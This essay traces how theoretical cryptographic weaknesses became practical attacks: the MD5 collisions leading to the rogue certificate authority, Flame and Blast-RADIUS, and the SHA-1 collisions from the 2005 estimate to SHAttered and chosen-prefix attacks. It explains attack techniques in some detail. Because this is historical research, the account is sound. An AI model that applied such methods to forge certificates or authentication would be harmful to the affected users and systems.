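# Theoretical weaknesses in cryptography and hardware that became practical attacks, and what they imply for AI failures known only on paper

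## What cryptographers call a break, and the saying that attacks only get better

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, and cryptanalysis is the study of defeating those methods. Cryptanalytic results often appear first on paper, as calculations showing that a cipher, protocol or chip is weaker than its designers claimed, when nobody can yet exploit the weakness or nobody has tried. Some of these results have stayed on paper, while others led years later to programs that forged certificates, read web traffic or took over computers. People who argue about the safety of artificial intelligence face similar claims about paper-only failures, which someone has argued for or derived but nobody has observed in a trained system. How much they can learn from the cryptographic record depends on the details of the cases.

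### Five tools

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash value, which serves as a fingerprint. A user who downloads a file can hash it and compare the result with the value the publisher posted. Nobody should be able to work back from a hash value to a message, or to find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash value. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible messages than hash values, but finding one should take too long to be practical. Hoffman and Schneier (2005), in *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols*, a memo for the engineers who write Internet standards, state that for a perfect hash of L bits, finding a collision takes 2^(L/2) attempts, while finding a second message that matches a given one takes 2^L. A collision takes far fewer attempts because the attacker may match any message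 with any other. Among k messages there are about k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^L, so a match becomes likely once k is near 2^(L/2).

A stream cipher encrypts a message a bit or a byte at a time. It uses a short secret key to generate a long run of random-looking bits, the keystream, and combines them with the bits of the message. The recipient, who holds the same key, generates the same keystream and removes it. This is fast and simple, but if a value appears in the keystream more or less often than chance allows (a keystream bias), each encryption leaks a little about the message.

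A block cipher encrypts data in blocks of a fixed size. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now used almost everywhere, encrypts 128 bits at a time by repeating a scrambling step, called a round, 10, 12 or 14 times depending on the length of the key. Messages longer than one block need a further rule for chaining the blocks together, and that rule can be weak even when the cipher is strong. Because full ciphers are hard to attack, cryptanalysts usually work on versions with fewer rounds and call the result a reduced-round attack.

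Stream and block ciphers require the sender and recipient to already share a secret, but public-key encryption does not. Each person has a pair of keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. This requires a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. In RSA, the best-known scheme, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. Because public-key operations are slow, software mostly uses them to agree on a key for a faster cipher.

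A digital signature proves that a message came from the holder of a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Signing a long message directly would be slow, so software signs its hash instead, which makes collisions dangerous. In the standard example, which Hoffman and Schneier repeat, a contractor prepares two messages with the same hash, one promising $10 for a job and the other $10,000. The customer signs the $10 message, and the signature is also valid for the $10,000 one. Browsers rely on signed certificates, in which a trusted company states that a certain public key belongs to a certain website.

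### Counting the work

Cryptographers measure an attack by its work factor, the number of basic operations it needs (such as hashes or trial encryptions), written as a power of two. An attack that needs 2^63 operations takes "63 bits" of work, and each extra bit doubles the number of operations. A machine that computes ten billion hashes a second would need about 29 years to compute 2^63 hashes (about 9.2 × 10^18) and about 3.8 million years to compute 2^80.

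Dividing the work among more machines shortens the time proportionally. A thousand of them finish 2^63 operations in eleven days, while 2^80 would keep a million of them busy for nearly four years. What is feasible therefore depends on how many machines and how much time are available, with no sharp cutoff. Schneier (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1*, used two real computations as yardsticks. In the late 1990s a group of cryptographers built a $250,000 machine that performed 2^56 operations of DES, the older American standard cipher, in 56 hours. A search through 2^64 keys that ended in 2002 took 1,757 days on the idle computers of 331,252 volunteers.

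Brute force, which means trying every key, works against every cipher except the one-time pad, whose random key is as long as the message and never reused. Brute force takes up to 2^n tries for a key of n bits. All other attacks are shortcuts, and Schneier (2013), in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*, measured a shortcut by the number of bits it takes off the key. The best attack on DES, which has a 56-bit key, needs 2^39 operations, as if the key were 17 bits shorter. But needing fewer operations doesn't by itself make an attack practical. This one also needs 70 terabytes of text that the attacker holds in both plain and encrypted form, and hardly any eavesdropper has that.

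### What counts as a break

Cryptographers call a scheme broken when someone finds a method that beats its claimed security, even if nobody has the means to carry it out. Schneier, in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* (2000), gave the example of a cipher that takes 2^128 encryptions to break by brute force. An attack that takes 2^110 counts as a break, although a machine doing ten billion a second would need about four quadrillion years to finish it.

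This sounds perverse to engineers, who use the word differently. Schneier (2002) wrote in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that to an engineer an attack is something practical now or perhaps in a few years. The strict definition still has advantages. It doesn't depend on who the attacker is or on what computers cost this year, so two people can agree on whether a break has happened. A break is also evidence that the designers misjudged their own design, and if they were wrong about eighteen bits they may be wrong about more. People who build on the scheme benefit from the strict definition too. Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer whose comment Schneier passed on in 2005, said that a typical design uses hash functions in dozens of places and that it wasn't practical for him to check whether a collision would hurt in each one. He said it was easier and safer to replace the function.

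Under this definition, the word "broken" gives an outsider almost no idea of the danger. When a reader of Schneier's blog asked in 2005 how broken the hash function SHA-1 was, he answered, "It's 2**69 broken."

### What the attacker has

A work factor means little unless the reader knows what the attacker is assumed to have. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the algorithm but not the key. How much else they assume the attacker has varies from very little to a great deal.

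In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has nothing but intercepted encrypted messages. Often some of the content is easy to guess, such as the standard header of a Word file, which makes a known-plaintext attack possible. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker gets the victim's system to encrypt messages of the attacker's choosing. The more of these messages an attack needs, the less useful it is. An attack on 7-round AES that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos produced in 2026 needs 2^89 operations and 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* says neither figure is remotely practical.

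In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker submits crafted ciphertexts and learns something from how the system handles them. An error message can be enough, without a full decryption, if it varies with what the system found when it decrypted the ciphertext. A system that leaks a little information with each answer to an attacker's query is called an oracle, and a web server will answer millions of queries.

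A side channel is information that leaks through time, power consumption, memory or errors, outside the intended output. Schneier (1999) wrote in *Risks of Relying on Cryptography* that until the first paper on side channels, the open research community had not considered using anything other than plaintext and ciphertext. He recalled an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codemaking and codebreaking agency, describing how a system fell to a sneaky method. "That's cheating," Schneier objected, and the man looked at him as if he had just arrived from Neptune. The anecdote bears on several of the cases that follow, in which the attacker had something that the designers' model left out and needed no improvement in the mathematics.

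### Three stages

A *theoretical attack* is a published method that beats the claimed security but nobody can yet carry out at full scale. A *demonstrated attack* is one that researchers have carried out from start to finish, on a real system or at full parameters. An *attack in use* is known to have been used against real victims.

A theoretical attack may be wrong, so faster computers alone may not be enough to demonstrate it. Schneier raised this problem in 2002 about a proposed attack on AES that nobody could run. He noted that some attacks have hidden problems that show up only when someone tries them, while others take less work than predicted. He complained that proof that such an attack works may come only when the attack is already a danger. Cryptanalysts partly address this by testing attacks on weakened versions of a cipher, but they can't be sure that the method scales up as they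 expect.

The labels also reflect only what is public, so an attack with no known victims may still have some. In the 1970s the NSA knew of a technique called differential cryptanalysis, which academics did not yet have and which broke several ciphers that outsiders thought secure.

### The maxim

The saying that attacks only get better was in print by 15 April 2000, when Schneier (2000) reported in *Crypto-Gram* on the contest to choose the AES. Researchers had found attacks on reduced-round versions of most of the five finalists, but nobody could use them to read a message. Schneier wrote that users need not worry about these attacks, but that they mattered to anyone choosing a standard, because "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." He introduced the line as an NSA saying. In August 2004, *Cryptanalysis of MD5 and SHA* (Schneier, 2004) applied it to hash functions. The attack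 on SHA-1 prompted further uses in 2005, including one in Schneier's memo with Hoffman.

The attribution is hearsay. In *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*, from August 2005, Schneier said he had heard that the saying came from inside the agency, but he didn't name a speaker or a document in any of these pieces. The wording also changed. By 2009 it was "the cryptographer's adage", and in 2013 the sentence was about cryptanalysis in general.

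For years Schneier quoted the maxim that attacks only get better, with little argument for it. In October 2015 he gave three reasons. Computers get faster, which speeds up any existing attack, and this is generally predictable. Researchers keep refining existing attacks, for instance by moving the work to graphics cards, and this is somewhat predictable. They also invent new attacks, which nobody can predict.

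These reasons differ greatly in force. Faster hardware makes each operation cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of operations an attack needs. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, hardware is worth one bit every eighteen months, and eleven bits take more than sixteen years. The 2005 attack on SHA-1 took off eleven bits at once, from 2^80 to 2^69. Anyone who sets a cipher's retirement date from hardware trends alone has therefore planned only for the predictable part of the problem.

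Read literally, the maxim is close to a truism. Published attacks remain available, so a new one can't increase the work that the best known attack requires. The exception is when an attack turns out to be wrong. The newsletter that printed the maxim in 2000 gave two examples a couple of paragraphs earlier: one cryptographer had withdrawn an attack two days after presenting it, and Schneier's own team had found that its attack on a weakened version of Twofish, the cipher it had entered in the contest, did not work. So the maxim holds for correct attacks on a target that stays the same. Vendors can make a working attack less effective by patching a protocol or a chip.

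The maxim does not imply that every attack becomes practical. A work factor can drop from 2^128 to 2^126 and stay there permanently, as some have. Schneier plainly never took the saying to imply otherwise. The 2013 essay repeats it but calls it fanciful that the NSA could turn its secret techniques against modern ciphers into practical attacks on ordinary traffic. When he did expect a theoretical attack to become practical, as with hash functions in 2004, he said so separately and qualified it with "probably".

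The saying also doesn't settle when to act. In 2005, Paul Hoffman and Bruce Schneier agreed on the state of the attacks but gave opposite advice in the same document. Schneier wanted everyone to start moving to a stronger hash function at once, before there was a panic. Hoffman answered that nobody had shown any discernible real-world effect on current protocols, that it was unclear which replacement would last, and that switching would leave systems unable to communicate with each other. He added that he would change his mind if a practical attack came before the experts had settled on a successor. They disagreed about whether moving early or moving late would do more harm, and the saying doesn't help estimate either.

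### "Completely theoretical"

The L0pht, an American hacker group, had its own version of the saying. Its website quoted Microsoft as saying "That vulnerability is completely theoretical", and below that was the motto "L0pht, Making the theoretical practical since 1992." In 1998, seven of its members told a Senate committee that any one of them could take down the Internet with half an hour of well-planned typing.

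Jericho (2017), in *That Vulnerability is "Theoretical"!*, reconstructed the motto's origin from members' recollections. Weld Pond remembered that a Microsoft spokesperson's remark had provoked the group into writing a working exploit, and that they coined the motto around 1995 and backdated it to the group's founding. Mudge connected the motto with a magazine article in which Microsoft called L0phtCrack, the group's password-cracking program, a theoretical risk. L0phtCrack came out in 1997, after Weld Pond's date for the motto, so the two accounts conflict, and nobody has confirmed which vulnerability Microsoft had dismissed. Microsoft certainly did talk this way, since Oakes, in *Windows NT Security Under Fire* (June 1998), reported its reply to Schneier's criticism of its software for private networks. The company said that updates had dealt with most of the problems and that the rest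 were too theoretical to be of major concern.

A cryptographer who calls an attack theoretical usually means that it needs more computation or more data than anyone has. The spokesperson the L0pht remembered used the word to mean that nobody had written the program yet, and writing it took a few weeks.

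## MD5: from a flaw in one component to forged certificates

Ronald Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991. People called attacks on it theoretical in both senses of the word. Until 2004, nobody could compute a collision. For the next four years, researchers could compute collisions easily, but nobody had used one to do serious harm. Meanwhile, companies kept using MD5 to sign the certificates that browsers trust.

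### Block by block

MD5 keeps a running state of 128 bits, which starts at a fixed public value. It pads the message, adds the message's original length at the end, and splits the result into 512-bit blocks. For each block in turn, a compression function takes the current state and the block and returns a new state. The final state is the hash value.

The compression function takes a state of four 32-bit words and a block of sixteen. In each of its 64 steps, it replaces one word of the state, using a word of the block, a constant, a rotation and a mixture of the other state words. It uses every word of the block four times. Finally, it adds the original state to the result.

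Mathematicians have proved that if nobody can find a collision in a compression function, nobody can find one in a hash function built from it in this way. A collision in the compression function removes that guarantee, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a collision in the hash function, because it may start from a state that never occurs when hashing a real message.

The design also has a weakness that attackers came to rely on. If two messages of equal length reach the same state at the end of a block, and their remaining blocks are identical, they have the same hash. An attacker therefore needs to make the states match only once and can then append any data, as long as it is the same for both messages. A signature on either message is then valid for the other.

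### From the component to the whole function

In 1993, Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers published the first flaw in MD5. They fed the same block into the compression function from two different starting states and got the same output. Stevens explains in *Counter-cryptanalysis* that the two states differ only in the top bit of each word, and that this difference can survive all 64 steps. When the function adds the old state at the end, the two differences cancel, because 2^31 + 2^31 is 2^32, which is zero in 32-bit arithmetic. An attacker could not use this flaw alone, because real messages all start from the same state, so the attacker would first have had to find earlier blocks that led to that pair of states.

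In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found two different blocks that collided in MD5's compression function, though from a starting state he had chosen. This was enough to turn some designers away from MD5. Donald (2004) recalled in *MD5 To Be Considered Harmful Someday*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, that SHA-1 was already the orthodox choice when he wrote an encryption program around 1997, although it was slower. Designers of new software could therefore act on a flaw in one component years before anyone had a collision in full MD5, but most existing systems kept MD5.

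In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang presented an MD5 collision at the CRYPTO conference in Santa Barbara. She and her colleagues had found two 128-byte messages that differed in six bits and had the same MD5 hash. *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 and applications* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2012) reports that the attack took about 2^40 calls to the compression function, compared with 2^64 for brute force. The next year, Wang and Hongbo Yu published a method that could produce a new collision in a few hours of computer time.

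Wang's team used a differential path, which lists the bits that should differ between two MD5 computations after each of the 64 steps, and in which direction. The attacker chooses a few bits in which two input blocks will differ and works out the path before fixing the blocks' values. A difference can often develop in several ways, for example depending on whether an addition carries into the next bit. To keep it on the path, the attacker sets conditions on individual bits, such as requiring one to be 0 or two to be equal. Any pair of blocks with the chosen difference that meets all the conditions produces the intended final difference.

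Wang's paths had roughly 300 conditions, by Stevens's count. Random blocks would almost never satisfy them all, but the first sixteen steps use each word of the block once, so the attacker can choose words that satisfy most of the early conditions and leave the later ones to chance. Wang's first pair of blocks led to two states that differed in a few known places (a near-collision), and the second pair removed that difference. Her team had found the paths by hand.

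### Why the first collisions looked harmless

In *MD5 To Be Considered Harmful Someday*, the paper that had prompted Donald's reply, Kaminsky (2004) reported that some people had hinted that the flaws were "purely theoretical". One reason for this view was that the colliding blocks looked like random data, and the attacker had little control over their contents. Another was that the two files had to be identical up to those blocks, because Wang's method needed both computations to reach them in the same state. This is called an identical-prefix collision. A contractor who wanted one signature to cover both a $10 and a $10,000 contract could not write the two prices into such a pair of files, because the files would differ only in a few bits of random-looking data.

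Kaminsky answered this by putting the harmful content in both files and making the gibberish determine whether it ran. He made two files, Fire and Ice, which started with different messages from Wang's pair and continued with the same encrypted program. The key was the SHA-1 hash of the message at the start of Fire, so a small loader could decrypt and run the program in Fire but not in Ice. An auditor might approve Ice, and a criminal could later replace it with Fire without changing the MD5 hash. In 2005 Magnus Daum and Stefan Lucks used a similar idea to make two PostScript documents with the same hash.

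The trick worked against a file-monitoring program only if the loader was already on the list of trusted files, which Kaminsky thought unlikely. In his announcement, he called the attacks "not wildly practical" but "not merely an academic threat", and expected the problems to get worse.

The argument that MD5 collisions were harmless because the colliding data was gibberish failed within months. In March 2005 Arjen Lenstra, Benne de Weger and Wang hid collision blocks inside RSA public keys, which look random anyway. They chose the remaining digits so that each key was still a product of two large primes. This produced two certificates with different keys and the same valid signature. Laurie (2005), in *MD5 collision in X509 certificates*, called it "Cute" and expected more similar results. But the owner's name comes before the key in a certificate, so both certificates had to carry the same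 name, and nobody could use them to impersonate someone else.

### Chosen beginnings

Marc Stevens removed this last limit with chosen-prefix collisions, in his master's thesis and in a 2007 paper with Lenstra and de Weger. The attacker chooses any two prefixes and computes blocks to add to each so that the hashes match.

The two beginnings leave MD5 in two unrelated states, and no single differential path can remove an arbitrary difference. So the attacker first does a birthday search, appending bits to each file and trying many values until the difference between the states has a special form. Next the attacker adds near-collision blocks, each of which removes part of the remaining difference, until none is left. Each block needs a new differential path, and Stevens wrote software to find the paths automatically. To show how much freedom the method gave, he and his colleagues made twelve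 PDF files with the same hash, each naming a different winner of the 2008 American presidential election, and published the hash as that of their prediction.

Stevens and colleagues list the cost of both kinds of collision as it fell, in calls to the compression function:

| Year | Identical-prefix | Chosen-prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2004 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
| 2004 | 2^40 | |
| 2005 | 2^37 | |
| 2006 | 2^32 | 2^49 |
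| 2007 | 2^25 | 2^42 |
| 2008 | 2^21 | |
| 2009 | 2^16 | 2^39 |

The work needed to find an identical-prefix collision in MD5 fell by 48 bits, or a factor of 2^48, in about five years. A single step accounted for 24 of those bits. Hardware that doubled in power every eighteen months would have taken 72 years to give the same reduction.

Even so, an attack on real certificates seemed impractical in 2007. The certificate authority, the company that signs certificates, adds a serial number and a validity period to each one. Both come before the public key, so the attacker would have to know them before computing the collision. The 2007 method also produced so many collision blocks that the RSA key grew to 8,192 bits, while some authorities accepted no more than 2,048.

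### The rogue certificate authority

In *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) described how they overcame both obstacles. In July 2008 they began looking for authorities that still used MD5. They collected more than 100,000 website certificates, of which about 30,000 came from authorities that the Firefox browser trusted. About 9,000 of those had MD5 signatures, and one brand, RapidSSL, had issued 97 percent of them.

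RapidSSL's serial numbers and validity periods were predictable. Its automated system issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the final button, so the team could choose the validity period to the second. It also numbered its certificates in sequence and typically issued 800 to 1,000 between a Thursday night and a Sunday night. The team would buy a certificate on Thursday to learn the current number, add about 1,000, and compute a collision for that number and a chosen moment on Sunday night. In the last hours they bought more certificates to raise the counter to just below the target. If no other customer bought one in the final half minute, their request got the predicted number.

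The team also had to fit the collision blocks into two quite different certificates. They wanted the second to belong to an intermediate certificate authority, which can sign certificates for any website. The field that marks a certificate as an authority's comes after the public key. Everything after the collision blocks has to be the same in both certificates, so in the rogue certificate both the key and this field had to come before the blocks. To make room, the team gave the ordinary certificate a very long domain name, which took up the same stretch of bytes as the rogue certificate's short name, public key and authority field.

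The collision blocks followed, 204 bytes in all. They were inside a 2,048-bit RSA key in the ordinary certificate and inside a comment field in the rogue one. Browsers ignore this field, which the team called a tumor. It also contained the rest of the ordinary certificate, including the statement that its owner was *not* a certificate authority.

A 2,048-bit key had room for only three near-collision blocks, and using fewer blocks requires a longer birthday search. The team's computation took about 2^51 calls to the compression function, far more than a collision with more blocks would have needed. They ran the search on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles in Lenstra's laboratory in Lausanne, where it took 18 hours. Computing the near-collision blocks took another three to ten hours on a high-end quad-core PC, and the team could make three attempts in a weekend.

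The attempts on the first three weekends failed because some certificates came back a second late and other customers sometimes took the predicted serial number. On the fourth weekend, at the start of November, RapidSSL signed a certificate with the serial number and time the researchers had predicted. The researchers copied the signature onto the rogue certificate, and it was valid. By then, they had spent $657 on certificates.

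Sotirov and his colleagues presented the result on 30 December 2008 at the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin, in a talk first announced as "Making the theoretical possible". The certificate let them impersonate any website to any common browser, even if the site's own certificate did not use MD5, so website owners could not protect themselves by switching to a better hash function. To prevent misuse, the team had dated the certificate to August 2004, so a browser would reject it as expired unless the computer's clock was wrong.

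The attackers overcame the two obstacles of 2007 in different ways. They could predict the serial number because of how one company ran its website, which no one could have learned by studying MD5. Shortening the key took substantial improvements at every stage of the mathematics, and Stevens and colleagues say the prospect of this attack motivated that work.

### What certificate authorities and vendors did

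In December 2004 Kaminsky saw no push to abandon MD5, apart from the refusal to certify it under US federal standards. Many certificate authorities voluntarily stopped using it over the next four years. The 2008 survey still found MD5 signatures from that year under six names: RapidSSL, FreeSSL, TC TrustCenter, RSA Data Security, Thawte and VeriSign's Japanese site. Sotirov and colleagues wrote that these authorities had ignored all previous warnings.

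That is the attackers' own view, and the certificate authorities had a defense. The collisions published before 2008 did not allow anyone to impersonate a website, and the researchers who made them had pointed out the obstacles. But switching was evidently not very hard. VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, announced right after the talk that it had stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates. It promised to stop using MD5 in its remaining website certificates by the end of January 2009 and offered customers free replacements.

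TC TrustCenter replied that the attack did not apply to it, because it used random serial numbers and no longer processed online requests automatically. Random serial numbers also protected many other authorities, which had probably adopted them for unrelated reasons. Microsoft and Mozilla published warnings, and the US government's computer emergency team told people, "Do not use the MD5 algorithm". Microsoft changed its rules for certificate authorities in 2009, and an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum, adopted requirements in 2011 that excluded MD5 signatures.

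### Flame

In May 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers in the Middle East, mostly in Iran. It recorded keystrokes, conversations and screens. Ars Technica's *Recent advances push Big Tech closer to the Q-Day danger zone* (2026) dates Flame's hijacking of Windows updates to around 2010 and repeats reports that the United States and Israel developed the program together.

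An infected computer posed as the route to Microsoft's update server for other machines on the local network. Those machines fell back from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one, and Flame sent them a copy of itself disguised as a security update. Windows accepts an update only with a valid Microsoft signature, which Flame had. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens trace the signature to Microsoft's Terminal Server Licensing Service, which gave business customers certificates for their software licences. Microsoft had been moving new signatures away from MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked this service, which still used MD5. The attackers obtained a harmless-looking licence certificate and copied its signature onto one that could sign software. Some older versions of Windows would have accepted the licence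 certificate without a collision, but the collision made the attack work on every version.

Only the forged certificate survives from the Flame attack, but Stevens had developed a way to detect a collision from just one of the two messages. Known attacks use only a small number of differences between blocks, and at some step the two computations agree completely or differ only in their top bits. His program applies each plausible difference to the surviving block, recomputes the missing partner from that step in both directions, and checks whether the outputs match. They matched for Flame's certificate, and the differential paths did not belong to any published chosen-prefix attack.

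So someone had developed a variant of the attack in secret and used it. Fillinger and Stevens found several parts of Flame's version less efficient than they could have been. They estimate that each collision took about 2^49.3 calls, compared with about 2^44.6 for the published method. Flame's version would have needed about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560 cores. The timing was harder than with RapidSSL because Microsoft's serial numbers included a count of milliseconds, so the attackers probably needed many attempts. Stevens's software had been freely available since mid-2009, so they may have built theirs before that, or had some other reason for not using his.

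### Blast-RADIUS and the uses that remain

RADIUS is a protocol from 1991 that lets a router, firewall or Wi-Fi system ask a central server whether to admit a user. It protects the server's answer with an MD5 hash of the answer, a random number from the request, and a secret that the device and server share. In 2023 Alan DeKok, who leads the most widely used RADIUS software, wrote that MD5 was broken but that it was "a testament to the design of RADIUS" that nobody had found a better way than brute force to forge these answers. In 2024 Goldberg, Haller and colleagues published a better way, the Blast-RADIUS attack, in *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful*.

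The attacker needs control of the network between the device and the server, and begins by entering a wrong password. The attacker holds back the device's request and reads the random number in it. The attacker now knows how the server's rejection or acceptance would begin, and computes a chosen-prefix collision between the two. The attacker puts the gibberish for the rejection into the request, in a field that the server must copy into its answer, and forwards it. The server rejects the password and hashes its answer together with the secret. The attacker then replaces the rejection with the acceptance and keeps the hash, which is valid for both.

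RADIUS puts the secret last, so the attack works without the attacker ever learning it. By the time MD5 reaches the secret, its states for the two messages are already equal, and adding the same secret to both keeps them equal.

The attacker has to do all this while the device waits for an answer. Goldberg and colleagues cut the time for a collision to about five minutes on a cluster of mostly old machines, and they estimated that about $50 an hour would rent more computing power than they had. Devices commonly wait only 30 to 60 seconds. The team succeeded against a Cisco firewall set to its maximum wait of 300 seconds, but they had to modify one Linux program to make it wait longer. On the Blast-RADIUS website, they answered "Yes and no" to the question of whether the attack was practical, and said that better hardware could make it tens or hundreds of times faster. The makers of all the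 main RADIUS software released fixes that require an additional check, HMAC-MD5, which uses the secret in a way that collisions don't defeat.

After the attack, DeKok changed his position and wrote that it was "no longer acceptable for RADIUS to rely on MD5 for security". His *Deprecating Insecure Practices in RADIUS* (2026), which is meant to make this official, was still a draft in July 2026. Goldberg and colleagues had also described a possible attack on the part of RADIUS that records usage for billing, but did not test it because they thought it would probably be harder. In 2025 three MIT students, Lee, Qiao and Yao, demonstrated an attack of that kind in *RADIUS Accounting Considered Harmful*.

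Collisions don't threaten every use of MD5. In August 2025 a member of a network operators' mailing list defended using MD5 to hash cryptographic keys (quoted in Mahoney's reply, *MD5 is insecure*, 2025). An attacker would have to match an existing hash, and nobody has published a practical way to do that. The argument is sound for that use, but people have misjudged which uses it covers. The Register's *The sloth is coming! Quick, get MD5 out of our internet protocols* (2016) reported that several major Internet protocols had kept MD5 on the assumption that collisions didn't threaten them. That year Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent showed that collisions did threaten TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, and computed one in about an hour on a 48-core machine.

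## SHA-1: twelve years from a calculated attack to a real collision

SHA-1 was the usual replacement for MD5. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it in 1995. A SHA-1 hash has 160 bits, so by the 2^(L/2) rule, finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^80 computations. Cryptographers call this figure the birthday bound.

Over fifteen years, researchers published work that lowered that number, and later researchers also calculated what renting the computing power would cost. The figures below come from *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) and *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020).

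| Year | Result | SHA-1 computations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Brute force | 2^80 | |
| 2005 | Collision, on paper | 2^69 | |
| 2013 | Collision, on paper | 2^61 | |
| 2013 | Chosen-prefix collision, on paper | 2^77.1 | |
| 2015 | Collision in the compression function, carried out | 2^57.5 | |
| 2017 | Collision, carried out | 2^63.1 | $110,000 to $560,000 for the larger of two phases |
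| 2019 | Chosen-prefix collision, on paper | 2^66.9 to 2^69.4 | |
| 2020 | Collision, on paper | 2^61.2 | $11,000 |
| 2020 | Chosen-prefix collision, carried out | 2^63.4 | $45,000 |

### The attack on paper

MD5 uses the sixteen words of a message block as they are. SHA-1 first expands them into 80, one for each step. It makes each new word by combining four earlier ones and rotating the result by one bit, so changing one bit of the block changes many later words. The 1993 version, now called SHA-0, lacks only that rotation, and by 2017 the best attack on it took just 2^33.6 computations.

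An attack on SHA-1 uses local collisions, in which the attacker changes one bit of the message and then changes bits in the next five steps to cancel the effect. The stretching rule allows only certain patterns of these changes, and the chosen pattern has to hold by chance through most of the 80 steps. Earlier attackers simplified the problem by ignoring the carries in SHA-1's additions. That was enough to break SHA-0, but in SHA-1 it led to contradictions in the first twenty steps.

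In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu dropped the simplification for the first ten to fifteen steps, where the attacker controls the message words directly. This let them connect any starting difference to the pattern that took the least computation in the remaining steps. As in the MD5 attack, a second pair of blocks then removes the difference left by the first. The attack needed 2^69 computations. Bruce Schneier wrote in his blog post *SHA-1 Broken* that the result "pretty much puts a bullet into SHA-1" for digital signatures, although he could not yet tell whether the attack was real.

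Since 2^69 computations were out of reach, other teams tested the methods on versions of SHA-1 with fewer steps. They found collisions for 64 steps with 2^35 computations, for 70 with 2^44, for 73 with 2^50.7 and, by 2011, for 75 with 2^57.7, which is 128 times as many as for 73.

In 2013, Marc Stevens reduced the work needed to attack all 80 steps to 2^61 SHA-1 computations. Others had estimated the odds of each local collision largely separately. He computed the odds of success exactly, by going through every path the allowed differences could take, and picked the conditions that gave the best odds. The attack now needed 1/256 as much computation as in 2005, but nobody had yet produced a collision.

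### A price tag in 2015

In October 2015 Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin published a freestart collision, the kind Dobbertin had found in MD5's compression function in 1996. Finding it took 64 graphics cards about ten days. In their abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *SHA-1 Freestart Collision* (2015), they call it "an important milestone" on the way to a collision in the full function.

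The team had also measured how fast graphics cards ran this kind of attack, and projected that a full collision, which no one had yet produced, would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 on machines rented from Amazon. Stevens and colleagues credit the new projections with an almost immediate effect. The CA/Browser Forum had been considering a proposal to let companies issue SHA-1 certificates through 2016, and its sponsors withdrew it. The designers of TLS 1.3 also dropped SHA-1 signatures.

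### SHAttered

A team from Google and CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, produced the first full SHA-1 collision in 2017 and called it SHAttered. The team used Google's ordinary processors, spread over eight locations, to find the first pair of blocks in 3,583 processor-years. It later used another 2,987 processor-years to find a second solution for that pair, which gave it some extra freedom in the next phase. It then used graphics cards to find the second pair of blocks in about 100 card-years.

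The second phase almost failed. The team's best differential path for the second pair of blocks had no solution, because it imposed more conditions on the first few steps than the message could satisfy. Several repairs made the attack require too much computation. The team finally used a SAT solver, a general program for logical puzzles, to find a working replacement for the first eight steps. Schneier had worried in 2002 that an untested attack might have hidden problems of this sort, and this one appeared twelve years after the attack was published.

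The work also came to 2^63.1 computations rather than 2^61, mainly because of the hardware. A graphics card runs threads in groups of 32 that must all execute the same instruction, so when one thread branches off, the others wait. Plain hashing hardly branches, but a collision search does. Researchers measure the search by how many hashes the same card could have computed in that time, so the waiting raises the count. The card still finishes much sooner than a processor. An earlier freestart attack on 76 steps took 2^49.1 computations by this measure on a processor and 2^50.25 on a graphics card, but the processor would have needed 150 days and the card about four.

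The result was two PDF files that display different pictures but have the same SHA-1 hash. As in Kaminsky's trick with MD5, both files contain both pictures, and the colliding blocks determine which one the reader sees. The files are identical up to the middle of the number that gives the length of a comment in a JPEG image. The first byte of the colliding blocks completes that number and differs between the files, so the comment is 383 bytes long in one and 371 in the other. The viewer skips the comment, so it resumes reading at a different place in each file and shows a different picture.

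At Amazon's list prices, the graphics-card phase would have cost $560,000. An attacker who waited for cheap spare capacity could have paid $110,000. The team was lucky, because the search takes on average about two and a half times as many partial solutions as they needed. With average luck, the lower price would have been about $275,000, so the 2015 projection was too low.

### Forging a PGP certification

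The two PDF files had the same beginning. A chosen-prefix collision, like the one behind the rogue MD5 certificate, allows different beginnings, but for SHA-1 it looked to need far more computation, mainly because of the birthday search. If further blocks can remove S different differences between the two states, the search takes about √(π · 2^160 / S) computations. The 2013 method could remove 192, so its search would take about 2^77 computations.

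In 2019 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin found 8,768 differences that a single block could remove, and combined several blocks to remove many more. They estimated the attack's complexity at 2^66.9 to 2^69.4, surprisingly close to that of an ordinary collision. For the actual attack they built a two-terabyte map of 2^36 removable differences and searched one block beyond it to reach about 2^38 differences. That cut the birthday search to roughly 2^62. They also made the search for each block eight to ten times faster.

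They ran the attack on 900 gaming cards between July and September 2019. They first estimated that Amazon or Google would charge about $160,000, so they rented from a smaller company that put gaming cards in ordinary PCs. They paid $75,600 and calculated that the same work would cost $45,000 at the lower rental prices available soon afterwards.

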